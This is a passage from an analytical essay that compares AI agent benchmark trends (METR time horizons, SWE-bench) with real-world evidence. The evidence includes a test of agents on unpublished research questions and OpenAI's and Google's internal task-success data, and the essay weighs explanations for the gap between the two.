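which is 30% more releases. A small rise in releases therefore doesn't show that the gain in coding was an illusion, although it could also mean that nobody needed most of the extra code. Downloads depend on how much software people want, so they might stay flat even if programmers had become far more productive.

### Unpublished research questions

Forecasts of very fast AI progress often assume that AI will take over AI research, where results are harder to check than a software repair. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do such research, using two unpublished papers whose answers couldn't be in any model's training data (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*). The researchers who wrote the two papers set out their main research questions, and the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer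 them. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents could do the engineering but had poor research judgment. They proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed course afterward. When their own AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent.

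The experiment covered only two cases. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the weakness is similar to the one METR found on its judgment-heavy tasks, and neither result would be surprising if models had mostly trained on work that a program can grade. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several generations of models to learn whether this ability is improving more slowly than benchmark scores.

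### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to METR-based forecasts comes from companies' records of their own staff's work. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay by Naam, compares these records with the forecasts. Naam used a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This rule implied a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's model and about six hours for Google's. Naam estimated from the companies' data that their agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By these estimates, the forecasts were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google.

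He also argued that the gap is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's data grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This claim rests on OpenAI's data alone, since Google published data for only one period.

OpenAI reported that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups, we can roughly fit METR's curve to March and to October.

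| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | about 19 months |

The result depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the data, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule, the 80% horizon should then double every 3.7 months and grow 3.8-fold from March to October. The 80% row shows far less growth than this. The 50% row also shows less, but its doubling time of five months is not dramatically longer than the 3.6 months on METR's newest chart, which uses the 50% level.

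The 80% row is much less reliable, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. Rounding in the published percentages alone could shorten its doubling time to about six months or turn the growth into a decline, while the 50% doubling time stays between about four and six months. Naam's 80% figure has a better basis than this one, because he worked from charts with monthly results for several task lengths. Still, OpenAI's figures for longer tasks support a milder version of his claim, that agents were improving quickly at real work but somewhat less quickly than the benchmarks suggest.

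### Other explanations for the gap

Part of the gap comes from whose time is used as the unit. Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, a factor of ten would reduce the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings, but a constant factor can't explain why a gap grows.

Real requests are also sometimes vague or impossible, which matters most at high success rates. If 10% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which raises the odds it needs from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. On the October curve, where β (which sets how quickly success falls with task length) is about 0.66, this alone cuts the 80% horizon by almost two thirds. If 20% were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. Naam adjusted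 OpenAI's figure upward for unclear requests and faulty tools, but it is hard to know how large such an adjustment should be.

The criteria for success also differ. OpenAI's figures count only tasks that agents completed on their own, and a researcher may step in just because that is quicker than waiting for the agent to find its own mistake. METR's agents never get help, so nobody knows how often a researcher would have stepped in.

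The tasks people give agents can also change, and OpenAI warned that this may have affected its success rates. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the models improve, the success rates will understate progress.

| | Share of easier tasks | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| October | 40% | 70% | 30% | 46% |

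The agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but its overall success has risen by only 4 points. Overall success can also rise without any improvement in the agent. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at, and the share of easier tasks rises from 20% to 80%, overall success rises from 18% to 42%. This 24-point rise is about as large as the one OpenAI reported, so changes in which tasks researchers delegate could in principle explain all of OpenAI's rise or could hide an even larger gain.

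A small change in the mix of tasks could move the overall success rate by several points, because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

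Seven months is also a short time to judge a trend, and Naam's comparison of growth covers only about four of those months. His forecasts for OpenAI and Google combine METR's horizons for older models with a rule that converts ECI scores into hours. If that rule fails for recent models, the forecasts will be wrong even if METR's measurements are accurate.

Naam would like all AI companies to publish data of this kind, and outsiders would learn more if they did. But if companies start competing on these figures, success at real work becomes another target. A company could raise its success rate by steering agents towards real tasks they already do well or by counting doubtful results more generously.

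### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results once a study looks at separate tasks and users instead of total output.

| Evidence | Inflated test | Real but narrow ability | Real but little-used ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks like those in the test, judged by people who need the result | Success is well below the score, and the gap grows with newer models | Success is close to the score | Success is close to the score |
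| Other kinds of work | Little improvement | Little improvement | Large gains wherever people try it |
| People with months of practice | They gain little more than beginners | They gain on some tasks and not on others | They gain much more than beginners |
| Output while the model stays the same | It stays flat | It levels off once people use AI for the tasks it suits | It keeps rising as more people use it |

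METR's merge study most closely matches the first row. It suggests that the level of SWE-bench scores is somewhat inflated, since maintainers judged the same kind of task and accepted far fewer solutions than the benchmark did. It is doubtful whether the gap grows with newer models. We would expect a narrow ability to produce both the wide differences between kinds of work at OpenAI and the rejected research papers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, gains grew over nine months, which suggests that people were gradually learning to use an ability the models already had, although the models also improved during that time.

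These explanations can all be partly true of the same trend, and a company with good records could estimate how much each one contributes. OpenAI could take a random sample of the requests its researchers made in March, run the March and October models on all of them with the same tools, and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Both models would get the same requests, so changes in what researchers delegate couldn't affect the comparison. Repeating the test with requests from October would show whether the newer model's advantage is larger on work that researchers have only recently begun to delegate.
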